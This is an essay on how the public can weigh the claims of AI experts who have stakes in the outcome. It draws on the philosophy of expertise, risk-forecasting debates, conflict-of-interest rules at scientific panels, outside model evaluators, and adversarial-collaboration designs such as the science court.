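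A listener can understand two results perfectly without knowing how the expert chose them, and the expert's stake is evidence about that choice. The same is true of reassuring results, as when a company reports two safety tests that its model passed.

Anyone judging the arguments needs to ask what the speaker has left out. A voter can ask how many tests there were and look for what critics say is missing. An official can go further and require companies to report every test they run.

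### Whether a novice can judge anything

The philosopher John Hardwig called our dependence on experts "blind". He thinks novices can gain knowledge from experts but cannot have good reasons for trusting one expert over another, so they are lucky if they trust the right one. Goldman offered his five sources of evidence partly as an answer to Hardwig. One source is how well each expert handles the other's objections.

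Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks experts with interests of their own can easily exploit non-experts who judge them by how well they answer objections. A coach can train a speaker to meet every objection with a confident reply, whether or not the speaker has an answer, and the non-expert cannot follow the content well enough to notice. Guerrero calls a situation "strategic expertise" when the expert knows much more than the non-expert, both know it, the gap comes from the expert's command of a whole field, and their interests differ in a way that gives the non-expert some reason to withhold trust. Patients, car owners and voters are in this position much of the time.

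Guerrero thinks a non-expert may need to answer four separate questions: whether the speaker is an expert, is more expert than a rival, is being sincere, and is likely to be right about this particular statement. Credentials mostly help show that someone is an expert, which few people doubt about Hinton or LeCun, and help very little in judging sincerity. Guerrero concludes that someone who simply accepts an expert's word in these situations doesn't gain knowledge, even if the expert is right, because they could just as easily have accepted a falsehood.

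He still wants people to use experts, with better checks. One check is to make experts share the risk. For example, Chinese airline officials responsible for preparing their computers for the year 2000 were to be in the air as the new year began. Sharing the risk discourages lying but does little to prevent sincere mistakes. It is less promising for AI, because the heads of AI companies already share the risk with everyone else, and they disagree about whether AI will lead to disaster.

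Guerrero's larger proposal is a public database that records each expert's credentials, past successes and past honesty. Legislators could draw experts from it at random, so that no one could hand-pick witnesses. He admits that this would help less in a field where everyone has the same bias.

Levy (2024) is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, arguing that a novice needs expertise in the field to apply any of Goldman's tests to a lasting dispute. To know whether agreement among scientists is good evidence, a novice must know whether the scientists depend on each other too much. But scientists depend on each other constantly, and how much of this is healthy varies from field to field. Track records are no easier to judge. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if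 governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, each side will say it was right.

Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their field. Levy thinks a novice who chooses between experts does something similar and at least as unreliable. He says people use Goldman's tests only to extend the trust they already have in certain universities, journals and newspapers. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions can check credentials carefully and still choose the wrong experts. Levy concedes that "trust well" may not be very useful advice, and he would rather change people's surroundings so that reliable sources reach more of them.

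Levy's argument is most convincing about old disputes such as climate change, in which skilled dissenters have had decades to imitate the marks of good science. He says that if track records could settle a lasting dispute, people would usually have used them already. That is less persuasive about AI, where the dispute is younger and new predictions keep coming due, some of which anyone can check. His pessimism also doesn't help people who would rather judge the arguments for themselves, an approach he calls "extremely unpromising". A novice who can't tell whether experts are independent is unlikely to do better with a technical argument about how AI systems acquire goals.

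### Following the consensus instead

If novices are bad at judging both arguments and individual experts, they might do best to believe whatever experts collectively believe. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defends a strong version of this view. He thinks your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other person equally well placed to judge, and on most subjects experts are much better placed.

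Suppose two equally competent people have discussed all the same evidence about whether a tree is an oak. One puts the chance at 80% and the other at 40%. A bystander who knew only this would say 60%. Lewis thinks that both of them should say 60% too, because neither has any more reason than the bystander to think that the other made the mistake. Reviewing their own reasons won't help, because those reasons already went into their first estimates and would be counted twice. A novice who disagrees with an expert should simply adopt the expert's estimate, just as someone with a sundial who can also read an atomic clock should use the clock.

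Lewis asks people who dismiss experts as biased, "How are you better?" An amateur may well have the same bias without the expert's knowledge. Even if only the experts are biased, their judgment may still be better than the amateur's. A drug company, for example, wants evidence that its drug works, but that evidence is easier to get if the drug works. So deciding that Amodei and Huang are both compromised does not give readers a reason to trust their own hunches.

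In a conference debate with Lewis in 2018, Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the design of online discussion platforms, accepted much of the theory but thought that people who tried to follow it would run into trouble. They would have to decide who the experts are, and their own opinions could influence that choice. For example, most theologians say God exists and most philosophers say he doesn't, but most philosophers who specialise in religion say he does. The people best informed on a narrow question would defer to others who knew less. And if everyone forms opinions by looking at everyone else's, a mistake can spread through a whole community.

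In his essay, Gregory Lewis answers the last problem by suggesting that people keep track of both their own impression and their belief after taking others' views into account, and usually share the impression. In the oak example, suppose the person who said 40% now reports 60%, and a newcomer whose own impression is 40% averages it with the two reports. The newcomer gets 60%, but the average of the three impressions is 53%.

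Habryka also put more faith in general reasoning skill. He said he would be torn between a good physicist and a superforecaster (a generalist with a measured record of accurate predictions) on whether cold fusion is possible. Lewis replied that modesty means deferring to whoever has the better record. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whom to follow.

Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer when experts are divided. On AI, that rules out both Huang's 0% and near-certainty of doom. It leaves a voter very unsure, which is different from thinking the risk is small. Choosing the right group to follow is also difficult. Lewis imagines someone asking in the early 1940s whether a vastly more powerful explosive was coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, but the Manhattan Project physicists, who were secretly building one, would have said yes.

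### Whether anyone is an expert on AI catastrophe

Deferring makes sense only if someone knows more than the novice. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone has special knowledge of how likely AI is to destroy humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

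Forecasters of AI extinction have no similar past cases to use, whereas insurers have the accident records of similar drivers. Researchers have tried using the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters also have no theory comparable to the one astronomers use to estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike. Astronomers can make that estimate without having seen such a strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are.

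Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts that rest only on the forecaster's own judgement "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

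A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. If someone who had called several elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does so except that he never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. But the number is so large partly because their two forecasters predict different events. If both predicted the same events, and only events with a true chance below 1% counted, about a thousand forecasts would be enough. So scoring can catch forecasters who overstate rare risks, but a good record on a thousand rare events in politics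 or the weather still wouldn't show skill at predicting what AI will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of existential risk from AI are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to enter the field, and within the AI safety community a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. One common scoring rule also gives forecasters an infinite penalty if they assign zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err upwards. These are reasons to doubt the high estimates, but the lack of past cases and theory is an equal reason to doubt the low ones.

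They object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, but not to the forecasts as research or as a guide to private decisions. They think a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, and that a guess isn't good enough. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm the people and companies that benefit from open models.

### Deciding without a number

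An official who discards the estimates still has to decide what to do. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists, calls for rigorous, replicated evidence before drastic action on AI and advises laypeople to be very sceptical of predictive models that lack academic consensus. A commenter objected that doing nothing would not be based on evidence either. The author answered that money not spent on AI can go to causes with proven benefits. That answer works well for a charity with a fixed budget, but less well for a legislature, which can regulate AI companies without giving up much else.

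Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar difficulty. They wrote that restrictive policies were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

Anyone who rejects a policy because the risk is too speculative is acting as if the probability were below some threshold that can be calculated. On the usual cost-benefit reasoning, a policy that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L is worth adopting when the probability of that loss is above C / (r × L). Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk, and the loss is valued at $100 trillion, which is surely too low for human extinction. The next table compares the resulting thresholds with the two medians from the 2022 tournament.

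| Cost of policy | Threshold probability | At the superforecasters' 0.38% | At the AI experts' 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.0001% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $100 billion | 1% | Reject | Adopt |
| $1 trillion | 10% | Reject | Reject |

The two groups differ by a factor of about eight, but they give different advice on only one of the four policies, so the official has to decide whom to believe only on that one. In a comment on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher he had quoted recommends settling the thresholds for specific decisions first, because the probability of doom matters only as it bears on those decisions.

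The method requires an estimate of the fraction of risk that a policy would remove, which is as hard to estimate as the risk itself, and some policies might increase the risk. The arithmetic also doesn't resolve the objection about legitimacy, since a government may need a stronger justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The cheapest policies come closest to this standard.

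Voters can't do this sort of analysis for every bill, but they can ask politicians for a threshold. Someone who calls the danger speculative should be able to say how likely it would have to be before they supported a given policy, and someone who wants to halt AI development should be able to say how unlikely it would have to be before they dropped that demand.

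## The case for relying only on experts without a stake

Supporters of interest-free panels, whose organisers screen members for stakes in the outcome, think scientific advice deserves the same protection as court rulings. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when that company comes to court, rather than hearing the case and leaving others to discount the verdict.

The best argument for relying only on experts without a stake is that the alternatives are too hard for the public to use. To discount a warning or a reassurance properly, a listener needs to know how often someone in the speaker's position would make it falsely, and nobody can look that up. Disclosing the stake doesn't provide this information, and in the coin-jar experiments it led advisers to exaggerate more. Few people know enough to judge the arguments directly. If the experts have nothing to gain, the listener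 can skip most of this work.

Experts with no stake may also know less, but that matters less for a panel than for a single expert, because averaging reduces random errors and leaves a shared slant unchanged. Suppose several experts estimate a danger on a scale from 0 to 100. Industry insiders know the subject well, so their random errors are only about 5 points, but their stake pushes all their answers 10 points the same way. Outsiders have no slant but make random errors of about 20 points. The typical error of a panel's average is √(b² + s²/n), where b is the shared slant, s the random error and n the number of experts.

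One insider is off by about 11 points and one outsider by 20, so the insider is the better choice for anyone who can ask only one person. Nine insiders are still off by about 10 points, while nine outsiders are off by less than 7. On these figures, outsiders do better once there are four of them.

The calculation assumes that the outsiders make different mistakes. If half the variance in their errors came from the same missing information, such as test results that companies keep private, nine outsiders would be off by about 15 points, worse than the insiders. A panel of experts without a stake is therefore most useful where the evidence is public.

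### How a panel keeps stakes out

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, gathers scientists to judge what causes or prevents cancer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and the US National Academies advise the federal government on scientific questions. All three have written rules on conflicts of interest and screen candidates in much the same way.

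The candidate first fills in a form. IARC sends its form with a preliminary invitation and asks about jobs, consulting, other financial interests, and research money paid to the candidate or the candidate's institution. The form used by the IPCC (2024) also covers shares, patents, testimony given for organisations with an interest in the subject, unpaid seats on the boards of charities and advocacy groups, and who is paying for the candidate's travel.

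Officials then decide whether the candidate can take part. IARC sends the official invitation only after this review and checks the declarations again when the meeting opens. At the IPCC, the scientists who lead the relevant working group decide before an author starts work, and the author can ask a separate committee to review the decision.

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) has the most exact test. People cannot serve on a committee if its work could "directly and predictably" affect their finances, or those of a spouse or dependent child. They also cannot serve if it could affect an organisation that employs them, pays them for advice or has them on its board. Assets worth less than $15,000 don't count, but there is no minimum for income. The watchdog group POGO (2021) wants the Academies to drop the asset threshold,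 because a member of a committee on drugs could have $14,999.99 at stake without counting as conflicted.

The IPCC lets people resolve some conflicts by selling the asset in question or staying out of the discussions it affects. IARC lets people whose knowledge it wants despite a conflict attend as "Invited Specialists", who contribute what they know but cannot chair the meeting, draft text that interprets the cancer data or help reach the conclusions. Companies and other interested parties can also send observers with scientific credentials, who must declare their interests like everyone else. An IARC code of conduct (2026) also requires experts to tell the other members about their interests and biases at the start, unless the chair or the secretariat does it for them.

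Each set of rules allows exceptions. The IPCC can keep an author with an unresolved conflict who makes a "unique contribution", but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. The National Academies allow an exception only when they cannot find an available person with the needed expertise and no conflict, and they must disclose the conflict on their website and in the committee's report. Apart from its exceptions, the IPCC keeps its conflict-of-interest forms confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends, so the public has to trust the people doing the screening.

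These rules are much stricter about money than about reputation. The IPCC defines a conflict as a situation where someone could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. It treats a strongly held opinion as a "bias", which it handles by choosing authors who disagree with one another. The National Academies will appoint people with strong opinions if they are open to changing their minds, but the Academies disclose any public position an appointee has taken on a central issue in the past five years.

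Suppose the National Academies set up a committee on whether Congress should slow AI development, a decision that could affect AI companies' profits. The next table shows how the Academies' rules would apply to five candidates.

| Candidate | Result under the rules |
|---|---|
| Researcher employed by an AI company | Cannot serve, unless nobody else has the expertise |
| Professor who earns $500 a year advising an AI company | Cannot serve, unless nobody else has the expertise |
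| Professor with $14,000 of shares in a chip maker | Can serve |
| Professor who left an AI company three years ago | Can serve, but must disclose the old job |
| Professor famous for predicting an AI catastrophe, or for ridiculing the idea | Can serve if open to changing their mind, but must disclose recent statements |

The professor who was paid $500 has much less to lose than the famous professor. The rules treat the paid professor as the one with more at stake, probably because a committee can check a payment but can't measure a reputation.

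### What financial ties did to votes on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Members report their financial ties, so researchers can compare the votes of members who have a stake with the votes of those who don't. Pham-Kanter (2014) made this comparison in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, using 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

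Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour that members with no ties had. For members who sat on that company's advisory board but no competitor's, the odds were 4.97 times as high. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives these results as probabilities. Members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the company, compared with 63% for those with ties only to it and 84% for those who served only on its advisory board.

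Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, a difference that could easily be chance). According to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014), those who had accepted speaking fees or similar payments from both sides were somewhat less likely to favour the company. One explanation is that their interests conflicted, since a drug's approval can hurt its competitors. Another is that experts whom several companies want to hire differ from other experts to begin with.

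Selection could also explain some of the 84%. A company is likely to invite doctors who already think well of its research onto its board, and they might have voted for the drug even if it hadn't paid them.

Even if money caused the whole difference, excluding these members would have changed few votes. On average, 13% of a committee's members had a reported financial interest, and about 13 or 14 people voted on each question. If all the members with an interest had been tied only to the company, each would have had a 63% chance of supporting it instead of 52%, and together they would have added about a fifth of a vote in its favour. If they had all sat on its advisory board, they would have added just over half a vote. Vote counts don't show whether these members also persuaded their colleagues, which may matter more.

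*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, a later study of the same kind of committee, casts more doubt on the size of the effect. It reports a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, but a significantly negative link under a broader definition. It found stronger evidence that members' expertise affected how they voted.

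Exclusive ties are the ones to worry about, but a stake seems to have distorted these votes much less than it distorts company-funded drug trials. This may be because a funder can influence how a trial is run, while a committee member votes on evidence that everyone in the room can see.

An AI expert with ties to several companies can still have a stake in the answer. Drug companies compete over each approval, so one company's gain may be another's loss. Ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might likewise cancel out on the question of whose model is safer, but not on whether AI as a whole is dangerous, because a law that slowed the industry would affect all three.

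### Who is left to sit on the panel

The standard objection to strict exclusion, as given by the IAP, a worldwide network of science academies, is that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and those positions may be the source of the insight a panel needs. The IAP concluded that no rigid set of standards would work. A New York Times article cites 2007 research in which 94% of American physicians had some relationship with industry, although for many this meant little more than accepting gifts.

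The FDA's experience suggests that experts without a stake are scarce partly because agencies have not tried hard enough to find them. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, counted the conflicts that members declared on two US vaccine committees from 2000 to 2024. On the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, the share of members with a declared conflict fell from 42.8% to 5.0%. On the FDA's vaccine committee it fell from 11.1% and stayed below 4% from 2010 onwards. Most of the remaining conflicts involved research funding. From 2016, under 1% of members on either committee declared consulting income, and the same was true of shares and royalties.

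One might expect two of these authors to lean in different directions. Genevieve Kanter also wrote the 2014 study that found bias in drug votes. Peter Lurie has a reason to think well of the FDA, where he was a senior official from 2014 to 2017, but he now works for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group that has long criticised industry influence. Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, describes the group's earlier finding that one in five members of 21 National Academies committees had direct ties to industries with a stake in the results. The group has little to gain by reporting that conflicts have become rare, which makes the vaccine figures more credible.

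Medicine has many university doctors to draw on. Far fewer people understand the most advanced AI systems, many of them work for the companies that build those systems, and industry money also reaches universities. An AI panel with a strict rule against conflicts of interest would have to exclude most of these people or make so many exceptions that the rule meant little. IARC's Invited Specialists are a better model, because company researchers could explain what they know and leave the conclusions to others.

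Some stakes would remain even if a panel found enough people without financial ties. Researchers who have built a career on a theory have a lot to lose if it is false. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* quotes a Tufts University report that such people "are likely to resist accepting" that their whole field has found nothing. It adds that experts who write medical guidelines can cite their own studies in them, which helps them get grants and promotions. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats this "intellectual bias" separately from financial conflicts.

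Screening can also miss money that arrives indirectly. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the FDA has paid less attention to the conflicts of representatives whose organisations get money from drug companies. An AI panel with seats for civil society would have the same problem. A campaigner may own no shares but work for a group whose donors made their money in AI, or whose income depends on public fear of it.

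### When the rule becomes a weapon

On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. His department, HHS (2025), announced this as a step to restore public trust. In a newspaper article, Kennedy wrote that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and made it "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine".

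Some of his evidence was real but old. He cited a congressional investigation from 2000, which found that four of the eight members who voted on guidelines for the Rotashield vaccine in 1997 had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines. The manufacturer later withdrew Rotashield because of severe side effects. Even here, it is unclear which vote would have served those members' financial interests, since an official recommendation could have opened a market for the rival vaccines or let Rotashield capture that market first.

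Kennedy was wrong when he told a Senate committee that 97% of ACIP members had conflicts of interest. Think Global Health traces the number to a 2009 audit that found omissions in 97% of disclosure forms. An incomplete form does not show that a member had a conflict, and the audit covered all of the CDC's advisory bodies, not just ACIP.

CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* points out that Kennedy's statement didn't describe any conflicts among the members he was removing. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS overhauls CDC’s vaccine advisory committee* reports that Tina Tan, president of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, called his allegations "completely unfounded". In his own article, Kennedy gave another motive, writing that without the dismissals the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028.

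His more serious argument was that the members were probably not corrupt but worked in a system of incentives and assumptions favourable to industry. A whole field would share this bias, and no individual's disclosure form would reveal it. That is a good reason to add members with different backgrounds, but it is too easy to use as a reason to dismiss people, because nobody can show that it doesn't apply to them.

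The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over the replacements. In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of them from serving and set aside votes by the new committee, including one to weaken the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B. The administration appealed only the ban on its appointees. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the appeal judges questioned whether Murphy had justified the ban. By early October, ACIP had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

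The case shows how much depends on who enforces conflict rules, not that the rules are a bad idea. An official who removes experts because of their stakes can replace them with people chosen for their opinions. The IPCC makes this harder by reviewing each person separately, discussing any concern with them, letting them appeal, and stating that a conflict is not a judgement on their character. Kennedy instead removed everyone at once. The same could happen to an AI panel. A government in a hurry to build AI could remove anyone who had worked for a safety charity, and one that wanted a pause could remove anyone who had worked in the industry.

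### The two international AI panels

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC's assessments. The British government commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. The report has two safeguards against political pressure. The 29 participating countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominate a member of an advisory panel, but the panel gives "technical feedback only" (Bengio, 2026). The more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

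These safeguards make the authors independent of the governments that nominated the panel, but they don't remove every stake. Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risks and founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Under the IPCC's definitions, his opinions would be a bias for other authors to balance, and he would have to declare his role at LawZero. The secretariat is inside Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that exists to study AI risks (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). On the other side, many of the governments on the advisory panel want their own AI industries to grow. A reader should rely on the report to the extent that these stakes are balanced.

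The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who will publish an assessment every year until their terms end in February 2029. The Inquirer reports that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, lists academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations among their backgrounds, so the panel doesn't exclude industry. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and to consider geography and gender when choosing its vice-chairs. The panel can also consult outside experts informally.

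When the General Assembly voted on the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel, the complaints about stakes were mostly about governments. Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. An American official objected to the "nontransparent" selection and warned that authoritarian regimes might influence the panel. Requiring experts to disclose shares and consulting fees would not settle either complaint. The IPCC's rule that people who write a report should avoid approving their own text on behalf of a government helps a little.

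### Evaluators who need permission

Neither international panel can examine an unreleased model without the company's permission. Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, are the people best placed to do so without working for the company. But the companies decide which version METR can test, for how long, and how much it can see of the model's inner workings or the company's own results. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. It added that this was not true of its other published reports.

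An evaluator that owns no shares in a developer can still have a stake, because it might lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. This dependence makes its criticism more convincing and its approval less so. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. An evaluator with guaranteed access would object to 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while one that fears losing access might object to only 40% of unsafe models and 2% of safe ones. An objection should raise the listener's estimate to 47% if it comes from the first evaluator and 69% if it comes from the second. If there is no objection, the estimate should fall to 2% with the first evaluator but only to 6% with the second.

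In an October 2026 exchange, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. The criticism deserves more weight than it would from an evaluator with nothing to lose, and the reassurance somewhat less.

The same month, a dispute at OpenAI showed that information can also depend on individual employees. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company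 of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both sides also have a stake, since OpenAI and the people who lost their jobs have reputations to protect. But even if a company has a legitimate reason to punish a leak, doing so can make other employees more cautious with evaluators. METR would then learn less, whatever OpenAI intended.

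One remedy is to put evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz wrote about "The Quest for Embedded Evaluators" in October, and in November Dario Amodei included the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline of legislation for the most advanced AI companies. Amodei also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and question staff directly, so they would depend less on what the company chose to send them.

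They would also spend their days among the people they were judging. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and it employs them itself so that a plant's owner can't fire them. An AI evaluator whom the company paid or could remove would be in a much weaker position. The IPCC counts a pending job application as a current interest, but not the possibility of applying later. Yet a later job at an AI company that pays far better than a regulator could be an evaluator's biggest stake, and the law would need to impose a waiting period before they could take it.

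## The case for making opposed experts test each other

Some people would rather set biased experts against each other than search for unbiased ones. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (Isch, 2025) quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who traces scientific objectivity to "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". On this view, a scientist's attachment to a theory matters little if someone else is just as eager to refute it. A non-expert could look at which claims survived the other side's best attempt to refute them, instead of having to find an AI expert without a stake or work out how far to discount each one.

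Making opposed experts test each other works much better when they can check each other's evidence than when they can only exchange opinions.

### Evidence that an expert can hide but not fake

In what economists call a "persuasion game," an interested party can conceal evidence but can't forge it. Suppose a company knows how its AI model scored on a danger scale from 0 to 100, and every score was equally likely beforehand. The company wants the public to think the score is low. It can publish the score or withhold it, but anyone could detect a false score.

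If readers took silence to mean an average score of 50, every company with a score below 50 would publish. Readers would then realise that the silent companies had scores above 50, with an average of 75, so companies between 50 and 75 would publish too. The same reasoning applies at 87.5, and so on until only the companies with the worst scores have any reason to keep quiet. A sceptical reader can skip these steps and assume the worst about any company that doesn't publish.

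Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, used this kind of model to examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sufficiently sophisticated reader who knows what evidence exists and what each party wants may not need competition. For a reader who lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for the reader's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

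When experts have opposed stakes, one side has a motive to correct a reader's mistake, whichever direction it runs. Suppose a naive reader believes the level of danger is 60. If the true level is 40, whoever wants the public to worry less gains by proving it, and if the true level is 80, whoever wants the public to worry more does.

A rival can correct the impression left by an expert who ran ten laboratory tests and showed a listener only the two that went badly. If the rival showed that the other eight had gone well, the listener should lower their estimate from the 31% that two bad results alone would justify to about 0.5%. A sceptical listener who knew there had been ten tests could reach the same estimate without the rival, because an expert who wanted to cause alarm would have shown any other bad results.

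Opposed experts can test each other's claims only if they have the relevant records. A critic who doubts a company's reassurances or warnings about an unreleased model usually can't get them. The experts' interests also have to be opposed on the point in question. Two AI companies competing for customers will readily expose flaws in each other's products, but neither gains by publishing a fact that would lead Congress to restrict them both.

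The method can also fail when one side has more money, even if nobody fakes anything. Suppose the danger is real, and each test gives an alarming result 60% of the time. The industry runs 20 tests and publishes only the reassuring results, while its critics can afford two tests and publish only the alarming ones. On average, the public will see eight reassuring results and about one alarming one. Requiring both sides to register every test before running it would fix this, but a government would probably have to impose that rule.

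### Opinions that nobody can check

Much of what experts say about AI concerns events decades away, and no rival can produce a document that proves them wrong. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this harder case in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). In their model, two experts who both know the truth speak in turn to a listener who can't verify what either says.

Consulting a second expert always helps the listener if the two experts want to push the listener in opposite directions, and never helps if they want to push in the same direction. When an alarmist exaggerates, someone who wants people to be calm has a reason to object, but a colleague who also wants people to be alarmed does not. A single exchange between opposed experts still doesn't reveal everything they know, but Krishna and Morgan showed that a longer debate with rebuttals can.

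This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which five interested warnings together were worth about as much as one disinterested warning, because each expert there had separate evidence and so each warning added something. Krishna and Morgan's experts already know everything, so another expert is useful only for keeping the first one honest. Real experts are somewhere in between. A second safety researcher may know something the first one doesn't, but is unlikely to catch the first one exaggerating.

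A listener who hears both sides should not just average their claims. Suppose an alarmist wants the listener to believe a figure 10 points too high, a reassurer wants one 10 points too low, and the listener averages what they say. Each expert will exaggerate to offset the other. If the truth is between 40 and 60, they will end up claiming 100 and 0, and the listener will believe 50 whatever the truth is within that range. A public that averages Huang's 0% with someone else's near-certainty of doom rewards both of them for exaggerating.

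### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the "science court", for settling scientific disputes that affect public policy. Advocates for each side would present their evidence and cross-examine each other in front of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute. These judges would publish a statement of the facts and leave the policy to elected politicians. In 1976 a presidential task force led by Kantrowitz recommended trying the court as an experiment.

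The proposal combines opposed experts with a panel that has no stake in the answer, and it requires less of that panel than IARC or the IPCC does. The judges don't need to know the field as well as the advocates do, because the advocates have a strong incentive to point out what the judges have missed.

No one ever set up a permanent science court. Critics objected that a court could not rule on facts without also ruling on values, since calling a power station "safe" involves deciding how much risk is acceptable. They also worried that a verdict would carry too much authority in a field where expert opinion was still changing, and that a trial rewards skilful advocates. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota tried to use a science court to settle a fight over a high-voltage power line. Farmers who opposed the line wanted to debate the need for it as well as its health effects, and the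 two sides never agreed on terms.

The objection about values is a good reason not to ask a science court whether AI is too dangerous to build. It is a much weaker reason not to ask whether a particular model can copy itself onto another computer without help, because judges could answer that question if they had the power to make the company hand over the evidence.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

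In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a study together. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman set out a protocol for this in 2001. Kahneman's earlier work had shown that people often rate a woman as more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the combination can't be more likely. Hertwig thought that people would stop making this mistake if researchers worded the question clearly and asked how many women out of 100 fitted each description. Mellers acted as arbiter.

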